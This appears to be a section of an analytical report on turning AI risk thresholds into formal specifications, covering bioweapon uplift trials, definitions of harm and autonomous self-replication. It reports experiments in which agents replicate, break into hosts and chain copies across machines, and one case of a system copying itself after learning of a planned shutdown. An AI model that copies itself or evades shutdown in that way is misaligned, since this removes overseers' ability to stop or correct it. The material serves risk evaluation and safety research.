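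"No uplift" is therefore a hyperproperty, a condition on a whole set of traces. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave the general account of such conditions in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A standard example comes from computer security, where what an ordinary user sees should not depend on secret data. One run of a program can't show a leak. Two runs can, if they have the same public inputs and different public outputs. The rule is therefore about pairs of traces, π and π′:

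∀π ∀π′ [same public inputs(π, π′) → same public outputs(π, π′)]

Uplift also needs probabilities. Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour's logic HyperPCTL (2018) can compare the probability of an event from one starting state with its probability from another. In that style, a limit on uplift would look like this:

∀s ∀s′ [twins(s, s′) ∧ ai(s) ∧ ¬ai(s′) → Pr(Y within T from s) − Pr(Y within T from s′) ≤ δ]

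In words, if two starting situations are alike except that only the first includes the AI, the chance of success differs between them by at most δ. The difficulty is defining "alike except for the AI" for people, not writing the formula, because an engineer can duplicate a computer program by copying its memory but can't duplicate a person. People with a chatbot may skip the library, trust bad advice or persist for longer, and these changes have to count as effects of the AI in the specification.

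Another kind of formula describes what would have happened if one actual trace had gone differently. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Bernd Finkbeiner and Julian Siber, 2023) adds operators for such statements to temporal logic. It builds on the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which "if C had been so, E would have been so" is true when, among the situations where C holds, E holds in those most similar to the actual one. To check whether a novice would have failed without the model, a program examines the traces in which the novice lacks the model and that are otherwise most similar to the actual trace. The user has to supply the measure of similarity, which determines whether the novice in those traces gives up, buys a textbook or asks another company's model.

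Uplift concerns a class of actors, whereas "materially contribute" in California's SB 53 concerns a single incident. Suppose that one novice in 1,000 would succeed without the AI and three in 1,000 succeed with it. At least two of those three succeeded because of the AI. The third may be the person who would have succeeded alone, or the AI may have misled that person and enabled someone else, in which case all three succeeded because of it. A trial of any size would produce the same two totals in both cases, so it could measure the uplift exactly without showing whether the AI caused a particular attack.

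### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to have internet access and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no teacher or written protocol. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

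The trial's preregistered main endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four of the people with language models (5.2%) and five of those without them (6.6%) did so, a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79.

This is weak evidence that the models gave no uplift. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the *odds* of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

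They therefore fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. Access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this sort by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any positive effect. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered one, but it suggests that a typical task did not become several times easier.

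### Which actor?

Hong and colleagues admitted people to their study if they had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Half the participants came from biological fields, so a stricter definition of "novice" would have excluded many of them. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

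Once somebody has defined the class, they must choose whether to consider its average member or its most successful one. A model that helps one novice in 100 a great deal and nobody else has little average uplift, but that one novice may be the person to worry about. A formula that begins "for every novice" would reject this model, while a formula about the average might accept it. Trials estimate averages, and although researchers can divide participants into subgroups, each subgroup is smaller than the trial. Hong and colleagues had enough successes to do this for only one task, and they found no kind of participant that clearly benefited more than the rest.

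Skill at using AI is also a property of the actor. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Lack of practice may not have been the whole problem, since people who used the models more did no better on the task where Hong and colleagues could check this. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

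*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and computer-based problems, with or without language models. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one molecular-biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. A novice who copied the model's answer would have done better than one who tried to improve on it. The measured uplift therefore depends on how much participants trust the model, and an attacker might trust it more or less than a paid volunteer does.

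### Which baseline?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and widely discussed exercise in which Soice and colleagues (2023) asked three small groups of students without scientific training to use language models to plan a biological attack. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they did not compare the students with anyone using only the internet. When researchers at RAND added that comparison, with 45 participants, the groups with language models did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 participants and also found no statistically significant uplift. The models in these studies are now several generations old, but the comparison is still necessary because a plan can look alarming even if a search engine would have produced the same one.

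Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the usual reason for choosing the internet as the baseline: it is the most easily accessible alternative. Internet access without AI is getting harder to find, since search engines now put AI-written summaries at the top of their results. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries with firewalls, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI tools. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search tab without the summaries.

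Some thresholds keep the baseline from changing over time by fixing its date. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic against those available in 2023. The world model must then describe people who have access to everything on today's internet except what AI has added since that date. No trial can recruit such people, so a control group with firewalls is used instead. It is a domain assumption that this group is an adequate substitute.

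One alternative is to compare each model with last year's models, which people already have. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, described below, the average score was 25% for people with only the internet, 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for people with the stronger Claude Opus 4. The Opus 4 score was therefore about 2.5 times the internet-only score, but only 1.5 times the Sonnet 4 score.

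A moving baseline can hide a large change. If each year's model multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.4, and the developer adds safeguards only when a single model doubles it, no model triggers the rule, yet after five years the chance has grown by a factor of 5.4. A fixed baseline reveals this growth, but it also attributes the full 5.4-fold increase to a mediocre new model even when everyone already has a better one. The fixed baseline measures how much AI has increased the danger overall, while the moving baseline measures what one more release adds. OpenAI's threshold requires the fixed comparison, although a company deciding whether to publish a model might reasonably care about both.

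Even a single document can change whether a language model provides uplift. On one of the eight sets of tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models scored 53.4% and novices without them scored 58.2%. The participants had received the key scientific paper with the task, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that finding this paper was most of what a model could have helped with. They also report that part of the instructions was missing and that models sometimes refused to help, so this explanation is only plausible.

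### Which end point?

A trial of biological-weapons uplift cannot use a successful attack as its end point, even though that is the outcome that matters. Researchers measure an earlier, safer outcome instead, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose.

Anthropic describes its trial in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Experts at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a rubric. Based on the average scores, the uplift was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. According to the same page, every participant's plan contained critical failures. If the end point is "a plan without critical failures", every group has a success rate of zero,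 so the difference between groups is zero and the ratio is undefined.

The table sets the results of the three studies side by side. All of them used models from roughly the same generation.

| Study | End point | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | completing the three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues | growing cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
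| Anthropic | average score for a written plan (Opus 4) | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |
| Anthropic | a written plan without critical failures | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Zhang and colleagues | correct answers on computer-based tasks | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.5 |

If "meaningful" meant at least doubling the baseline figure, mid-2025 models would give meaningful uplift in answering questions and writing plans, but the results would not establish meaningful uplift in laboratory work. These findings don't contradict each other, because each row uses a different Y in the formula.

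Smaller decisions also affect the result of the comparison. On the cell-growing task, the advantage of the group with language models narrowly missed statistical significance when Hong and colleagues counted all 153 participants. It was significant (79.7% against 62.5%) when they counted only the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The group with language models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. With a shorter period T, some people in the internet group who eventually succeeded would have counted as failures. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, more people in the group with language models completed the step than in the internet group, even though fewer of them finished the core sequence.

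Uplift on a whole project can be much larger or smaller than uplift on its individual steps. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success without AI and a 70% chance with it. The ratio at each step is 1.4, but the chance of completing all ten rises from about 0.1% to 2.8%, a ratio of 29. If the project also requires a step the actor can never complete, such as obtaining a restricted material, the chance of success is zero with or without AI. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Peppin and colleagues argue that information is only an early link in a chain that includes materials, skills and equipment. In June 2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that existing evaluations were not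 strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, partly because the evaluations left out such physical bottlenecks.

A specification that uses one of these end points needs a domain assumption to connect that end point to the weapon. For example, it might assume that nobody who fails to write an adequate plan in two days will succeed in a year. This may be false, because a real attacker could spend the year correcting the plan.

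### Difference or ratio?

Three invented cases show how the choice of measure can reverse a verdict.

| Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 points | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 42% | 2 points | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4 |

A rule against tripling the chance of success covers only the first case, while a rule against adding a full percentage point covers only the other two. If 1,000 people try, the AI adds two successes in the first case and 20 in the second. The difference is therefore better for counting extra attacks, and the ratio is better for judging how fast a rare danger is growing.

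Researchers often report the measure in the last column. Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is a ratio of roughly 3.5. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two differ more as success becomes common, as in the bottom row. A threshold of "four times" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

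Trials cannot detect very small differences between rare events. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, researchers would need about 8,000 people per group. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 per group. Uplift is also hard to detect when nearly everyone succeeds without AI, because there is little left to improve. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot study with eight people on basic laboratory protocols and saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

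The same ceiling appeared in Anthropic's planning trial. Anthropic had decided that a fivefold uplift, or a raw increase of 80 percentage points, would create significant additional risk. The control group then scored 25%, so reaching these thresholds would have required scores of 125% and 105% on a scale that stops at 100%. The formula "ρ ≥ 5" was well defined, but it was false whatever the model could do. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* reproduces an exchange in which someone raises this problem with the fivefold threshold and is told that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out".

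### Where "meaningful" begins

Anthropic also set a lower threshold, judging that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, so a formula requiring ρ ≤ 2.8 would have counted it as a pass. But Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and it applied them. That was sensible with such small groups. Anthropic gives the control group's score as 25% ± 13%. If the ± is a margin of error for the average, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the other group's score.

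One way to derive a cut-off is to work backwards from consequences. If N people make a serious attempt in a given period, the expected number of extra successes is N × Δ. With 100 attempts in a decade and a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, that is 0.2 extra successes. If each success killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 20,000 deaths, which few people would call meaningless. Anyone who has decided what expected toll is tolerable can solve for Δ. This is a reason to measure uplift as a difference rather than a ratio, but N is little more than a guess. The AI may also increase N by making people believe that they could succeed. Trials recruit and pay volunteers, so they cannot show how many more people would try because of an AI.

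The thresholds are too broad to be useful if read literally. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that on a "very literal reading" many models already give "significant help" to the relevant people, because they increase general productivity. A program that translates emails would help a weapons team in this sense. Anthropic says its threshold on novel weapons refers to something much larger, such as the change that continuous access to a world-leading expert would bring. Assessing uplift therefore means asking how close the AI comes to such an expert, as well as how far it exceeds the internet.

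In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, though the case was less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The threshold is about *significantly helping* such actors to make novel weapons. Anthropic's two judgments are consistent if the uplift is toward an end point other than novel weapons, or if "significantly" means more in the threshold than in the assessment. A formula would have to use a different predicate for each.

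### Trials with 2026 models

To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no experience of biological weapons to write a complete protocol for producing a known virus. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, each of which would guarantee that the procedure failed. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group's protocols were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 a notable result.

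There was uplift compared with the internet, but none was visible when the end point was a working protocol, because every group scored zero. Mythos Preview also did the task alone in five runs and averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists apparently did not improve the average. If the same is true of novices, their expertise will stop mattering for written end points, and the "with AI" half of the formula will reduce to what the model can do alone.

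In a second trial, ten such biologists used Mythos Preview to construct catastrophe scenarios. Graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They rated uplift from the finished plans, so they had to imagine what the biologists would have produced without the model.

Both trials ended with written work and did not test laboratory work. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence about hands-on work comes from systems more than a year old. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, urges Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants and to have third parties assess the risk independently.

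### Formal definitions of harm

Uplift doesn't measure how bad the end point is, or for whom. Several researchers have tried to define harm mathematically. Their definitions use a *causal model*, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on others. To work out what would have happened otherwise, they change one variable, keep the background circumstances fixed and recalculate the rest.

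Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a *default action*, such as doing nothing. A utility function U gives a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. The harm done by an action is the amount by which it leaves somebody worse off than the default would have, and it counts as zero when the person is no worse off:

harm = E[max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome))]

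Here E stands for the average over the background circumstances, which nobody knows exactly. Benefit is the same expression with the two utilities exchanged.

Suppose that 50 of 100 patients would survive without treatment and that 80 would survive with either of two drugs. The first drug saves 30 patients and kills nobody, while the second saves 50 and kills 20 who would have survived without it. Comparing survival rates would not distinguish the drugs, but only the second does harm by this definition.

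The definition applies directly to uplift. The action is giving novices an AI system, the default is withholding it, and U is −1 if an attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. The harm is then the chance that a novice succeeds with the AI and would have failed without it. The benefit is the chance that the AI misleads a novice who would have succeeded alone. Harm minus benefit equals Δ. A rise in the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% could be 0.2 percentage points of harm and no benefit, or 0.3 points of harm and 0.1 of benefit. Telling these cases apart requires the causal model, because even a perfect trial measures only Δ. Δ is enough if the aim is to limit the number of attacks, but the split matters for the victims of attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

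Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* d instead of a single default action. An action x harms somebody if two conditions hold:

- the outcome o is worse for that person than the default, so U(o) < d;
- there is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The default utility d distinguishes harming people from failing to improve their lives. If a company keeps a helpful medical model to itself, patients are worse off than they could have been. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether d assumes access to the model. For victims of a biological attack, d is easier to set, since anyone would rank being alive and well above being killed.

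"Caused" in the second condition has a technical sense that covers cases with a backup cause. Suppose a novice gets a missing piece of advice from chatbot A, but would have asked chatbot B and got the same advice if A had refused. If A refuses, the novice turns to B and the attack still happens. A therefore did no harm under the definition by Richens and colleagues, with "A refuses" as the default action. Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to be held at their actual values while A's advice is removed, including the fact that the novice never asked B. With that fact held fixed, removing A's advice prevents the attack, so the advice caused the attack and did harm.

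Richens and colleagues object that this is too permissive. They argue that being a cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient, and that the freedom to choose which facts to hold fixed produces false positives. Beckers and colleagues also define "strict harm", which does not allow that choice. Richens and colleagues say strict harm is essentially their own definition, except that it takes the largest harm over all possible default actions and adds a cut-off at the default utility.

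The case of the two chatbots is the baseline problem applied to a developer whose competitors have already released comparable models. A new release may give no uplift and do no strict harm compared with a world that already contains those models. Every developer could make this argument, even though the attack could not have happened if all of them had refused. The broader definition would let a court hold A responsible, but it would not help a regulator predict how many attacks A's refusal would prevent.

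Neither definition sets a threshold for how much harm is too much. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the harm to one person as the shortfall from the default utility or from the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. They argue that the natural measure for society, the sum of everyone's expected harm, can give unacceptable answers, such as treating a tiny risk of disaster for a few people as equivalent to a trivial harm for very many. They also discuss other ways of weighing probabilities. Biological weapons are an extreme case of a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. The definitions take the probabilities in the causal model, the default and the utilities as given. Biologists can supply evidence for some of the probabilities, but somebody still has to choose the default and the utilities.

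## Autonomous replication as a formal property

*Autonomous replication* means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. Developers treat this ability as a warning sign that people could lose control of AI, because shutting down one copy would no longer shut down the system. Of the hazards in the thresholds, replication should be the best candidate for a formula. A single trace can show it, such as one in which a copy of the model runs on a stranger's computer, whereas uplift only shows up in a comparison between two situations. The files, programs and machines involved also have exact descriptions. Computer scientists wrote much of the formula in the 1980s, when they defined computer viruses.

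### Viruses and self-reproducing programs

Fred Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, calls a program a virus if it can infect other programs by modifying them to include a "possibly evolved copy of itself". His formal definition, which Diomidis Spinellis restates, uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Take a machine M and a set V of symbol sequences. V is a set of viruses for M if every v in V satisfies:

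always [M starts reading v → eventually M writes some v′ ∈ V elsewhere on the tape]

The new sequence v′ may differ from v, so a virus can mutate as long as each version produces another member of the set.

This definition has no vague predicates, but it depends on M as much as on v. Cohen showed that any finite sequence of symbols is a virus for some machine, and that for some machines every sequence is a virus. A photocopier is a rough example of the latter, since it copies any page placed on it. Whether a file of model weights replicates also depends on the tools and computers around it, so specifying even this hazard requires a world model.

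Cohen treated infection as separate from harm. One of his examples is a virus that asks the user's permission, compresses a program to save disk space, and attaches itself to decompress the program later. Compilers and text editors, which can reproduce their own code, also fit his formal definition of a virus.

Adleman (1988), in *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses*, treats a virus as a function A that turns each program p into an infected program A(p). Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion (2006), in *On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective*, restate his definition, under which an infected program does one of three things, depending on the programs and data on the computer:

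- injure: it does something that does not depend on which program p was;
- infect: it does p's job and may then replace other programs with their infected forms;
- imitate: it does exactly what p would have done.

The formula for "injure" requires only that A(p) and A(q) give the same result for any programs p and q, whether or not that result is harmful. A virus that deletes every file meets this condition, and so does one that prints "happy birthday" whichever program the user opens.

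Bonfante and colleagues point out that Adleman's definition keeps the number of programs fixed, so it leaves out what he called "organisms", which copy themselves without modifying any other program. An AI system that installs itself on an empty server is an organism in this sense. Specifying replication by an AI system therefore requires only the part of the theory that covers reproduction.

That half rests on *Kleene's recursion theorem*, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved before anyone wrote a virus. It states that for any computable function g, there is a program e such that, for every input x:

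e(x) = g(e, x)

For any computable operation g(e, x) on a program's code e and an input x, some program performs that operation on its own code. If g(e, x) is e, the program prints its own code. If g(e, x) means "install e on machine x and start it", the program replicates itself on machine x and starts the copy.

Bonfante and colleagues give a short proof. Let S(p, y) be the program p with the data y stored inside it, so that running S(p, y) on x is the same as running p on y and x. Choose p to be a program that takes y and x and computes g(S(y, y), x). Let e = S(p, p), which is p with its own code stored inside it. Running e on x is then the same as running p on p and x, which gives g(S(p, p), x) = g(e, x).

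The same trick works in English:

Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints the whole line again. The unquoted half acts as the program, and the quoted half is the copy of the program stored inside it.

The theorem holds in every general-purpose programming language. Programs rarely need the trick, because an operating system usually lets a program read its own file. Installers and backup software copy programs every day, and a data centre may start a second copy of a model whenever the first is busy. The existence of a copy is therefore easy to define, but it is far too common to be the hazard.

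### Working definitions for AI systems

Researchers who test AI systems for replication have added further conditions. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, require that the system "autonomously creates a running, separated copy of itself", with the same functionality, on a device it can access. "Separated" means that the copy keeps working if the original stops. This condition excludes most commercial models, which an agent can reach only over the internet, because a copy of such an agent would stop working if the developer switched off the server that runs the model.

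In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), autonomous replication requires the system to copy its weights, its application code and the software environment in which they run. The replica must be complete and functional and run on other machines or clusters "without human supervision".

The definition in *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also requires replication to persist. This benchmark grades replication and persistence on separate scales from 0 to 5. The replication scale runs from copying a file within one folder to managing copies across many systems. The persistence scale runs from a copy that ends with its parent process to one that survives at the hardware level.

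The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, breaks replication into components. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's RepliBench benchmark has 20 tasks, including passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The 11 tasks that AISI tracks over time cover four components: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. It is a domain assumption that a model that can do these parts separately can also do them in sequence.

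None of these definitions requires the new host to be off limits to the agent. By their wording, an agent that follows its owner's instructions to install itself on the owner's second computer has replicated.

### A formula and its predicates

The hazard is roughly that a functional copy runs on an unauthorised host and stays running. For a model m, it could be written:

eventually ∃c ∃h [copy(c, m) ∧ unauthorised(h) ∧ unaided(c, h) ∧ throughout the next T: running(c, h)]

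Here c is a program, h is a host and T is a length of time. The formula is true of a trace if, at some point, a copy c of m is on an unauthorised host h, got there without human help, and runs there throughout the next T. The safety specification is that no trace satisfies this formula. *Running* is almost as good a predicate as *opening* was for the gate, because anyone with access to the host can list its active programs, but the other predicates are harder to check.

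Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of general ability, and an investigator finds one of the following running elsewhere. The scores are invented.

| What is running | Score | Same file? | Within 5 points? | Made by altering the original weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 80% | yes | yes | yes |
| The weights, rounded to save memory | 77% | no | yes | yes |
| A version fine-tuned for hacking | 72% | no | no | yes |
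| A smaller model trained on the original's answers (a *distilled* model) | 61% | no | no | no |
| An unrelated open model | 79% | no | yes | no |

A computer can quickly check whether two files are identical, but changing a single weight makes the check fail. The score test excludes the hacking version, which may be the most dangerous item in the table, and includes a model unrelated to the original. Testing whether somebody made the new weights by altering the old ones requires knowing their history, which the investigator may not be able to recover. The distilled model fails all three tests, even though it may have learned most of what matters.

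Tolerances also add up over generations. If a copy may score up to five points less than its parent, the tenth-generation copy can score 50 points less than the original. Marion, one of Bonfante's co-authors, notes that successive generations of a virus may compute different things, for example when somebody updates it with new functions.

Pan and colleagues require equal functionality because the replica must be able to replicate in turn. That reason supports a looser condition, since a different model might replicate just as well. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 break into a target and install the weights of another model, Qwen3.5. Opus did not copy itself by any test in the table, but if the Qwen agent can install its own weights on the next machine, a population of AI agents still spreads.

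Cohen's definition handles this case better than a similarity test does. Let V contain the Opus agent and the Qwen agent. Opus sets up Qwen, and Qwen sets up another Qwen agent, so each member of V sets up a member of V, however alike or different they are. But "can set up another member" is a claim about capability, so it needs a budget and a probability like any other.

An exact predicate for *unauthorised* would have to state whose permission counts, for what purpose, and whether permission obtained by deception is valid. A developer could list its own hosts and treat all others as unauthorised, but that would include the host of anybody who downloads and runs a model with published weights. Testing for the host owner's consent instead leaves unclear cases. For example, an agent that rents a server under a false name has the provider's consent, but obtained it by deception. Some RepliBench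 tasks are of this kind.

A developer also cannot see most of the world's computers, so in Jackson and Zave's terms, "no copy runs on any unauthorised host" is a requirement rather than a specification. The nearest specification would restrict what leaves the developer's own machines, for example by limiting outgoing data.

In the tests, people chose the models, wrote the agent software and told the system to replicate. Pan and colleagues still describe the process as free of human intervention because nobody stepped in after the instruction. That convention is checkable, but the formula oddly excludes an agent that tricks a helpdesk worker into opening an account, because a human has helped.

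For a rule about conduct, the simplest way to handle *unaided* is to delete it. The resulting specification is a sound over-approximation that forbids functional copies on unauthorised hosts however they got there, including by theft, which developers want to prevent anyway. Deleting the word doesn't work for a capability threshold, because with enough human help any file can end up on any computer, so every model would cross the threshold.

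A stricter reading of "autonomous" would also exclude replication that someone requested. AISI reports no evidence so far of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues do report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down, then copied itself without explicit instructions. The researchers had built that scenario, so whether the copying was spontaneous depends on how much of the situation counts as a prompt.

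Lastly, the copy must stay running. Without the time limit T, the formula would require it to run for ever, and no finite log could ever show that the hazard had occurred. A limit of a week solves this but leaves a mistake in the formula. Suppose that each copy survives for only six hours before someone deletes it, and that it always starts another copy elsewhere first. After a week, 28 copies have run one after another and the population is still alive, but no single copy has lasted a week, so the formula is false. The fix is to move the quantifiers inside the time operator:

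eventually throughout the next T: ∃c ∃h [copy(c, m) ∧ unauthorised(h) ∧ unaided(c, h) ∧ running(c, h)]

The new formula requires only that, at every moment of the week, at least one copy is running on an unauthorised host. This change matters for containment because defenders must now remove every copy. A single-host persistence score, such as the one in SOCK, measures the quantity in the first formula.

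### What the tests have found

Pan and colleagues built 32 AI systems by combining openly available language models with agent software. They told each system to replicate, without explaining how, and gave it ten trials. The target was an isolated software environment on one of their own servers. A trial succeeded if the copied model and its agent software were running there and answered queries. Eleven systems succeeded. One success in ten trials was apparently enough for a system to count, since the 11 include a model with 14 billion parameters, and the reported success rate at that size was 10%. The rate rose to 70% for a model with 123 billion parameters.

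These results show that fairly small models could carry out the whole sequence by early 2025. They are weaker evidence about the predicates in the formula. A copy that answers queries may not have the same abilities as the original, and it need not last a week. The researchers had also provided the host.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tested stronger models on separate components of replication, and the models could complete only a few. Pan and colleagues used different tasks and agent software, which prompted the model to plan three steps ahead, so the results do not contradict each other.

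The two groups define self-replication in nearly the same way but set different thresholds for how much of it is too much. Pan and colleagues call self-replication one of the principal red lines for AI and report evidence that 11 systems had crossed it. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab placed most of the models it tested in its green zone for self-replication, a few reasoning models in its yellow zone, and none over its red line. Both groups tested several of the same Llama and Qwen models.

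In the SOCK tests, eight models each attempted five small tasks, and Raizada and colleagues count 26 successes in 40 attempts. The tasks reached only level 2 of 5 on each scale and tested less than their names suggest. A model could pass the task on starting a new process by running any harmless command, and it could pass the task on copying itself to a neighbouring container even if the copy didn't run. The containers had about two gigabytes of memory, far too little for the weights of a model such as GPT-5, so the models were copying agent software that still depended on a remote server.

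Raizada and colleagues also combine success, speed, stealth and economy into a single score. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but scored 7.58, because it was slow and went over its resource budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76. The score is exact, but it would make a poor definition of dangerous replication, because a threshold of 40 would flag Claude 3.5 Sonnet and not Gemini 2.5 Pro.

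The longest series of results comes from the UK AI Security Institute. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60% on those tasks. The strongest models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, in which they had to obtain money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep access to them.

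AISI warns that the tasks are simpler than the real actions, and that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, goes further by requiring the agent to break into the target, whereas in earlier studies it already had access. It also tests chains, in which a replica breaks into another target and sets up a replica of its own, and reports one that ran across three hops with the full weights transferred each time. The researchers believe they are the first to show either. Opus 4.6 broke in and installed the Qwen weights in 81% of attempts, and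 GPT-5.4 did so considerably less often. These are still test targets, and the results do not show that a replica would survive for a week while people tried to remove it. But the tests are getting closer to what the formula describes, especially for the term *unauthorised*.

### Why no program can check every program

Even if all the predicates were settled, no program could correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will replicate.

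*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) argues that virus detection is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can correctly decide whether any given program is a virus. Suppose such a program, D, existed. Then one could write a program P that runs D on P itself, does nothing if D returns "virus", and infects another program if D returns "not a virus". (P can refer to its own code because of Kleene's recursion theorem.) D would be wrong about P in either case, so D cannot exist. The same argument works if "infects another program" is replaced with "sets up a copy on an unauthorised host".

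The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in 1953. *Rice's theorem* states that any property of what a program computes is undecidable if some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as being under 100 lines long, which anyone can check by counting. In the table of copies above, "same file" is a property of the text, while "behaves the same on every input" is a property of behaviour, which no program can decide in general.

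Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to harm. They start from the *halting problem*, the question whether a program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer it correctly in every case. For any program T with input I, Alfonseca and colleagues construct another program:

1. Run T on I.
2. Then harm humans.

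Suppose a new program runs an existing program, T, and then harms humans. If T harms nobody while it runs, the new program harms humans exactly when T finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a program is harmful would therefore also solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

The argument does not depend on what harm is, and its conclusion would be the same if step 2 were "replicate" or "print the letter A". Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that "this program harms humans" already has a definite truth value. Their theorem is about deciding the predicate *harmful* once somebody has defined it, and defining it is a separate difficulty.

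To apply this theorem to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine by letting it act only when it will do no harm.

### What the theorems leave open

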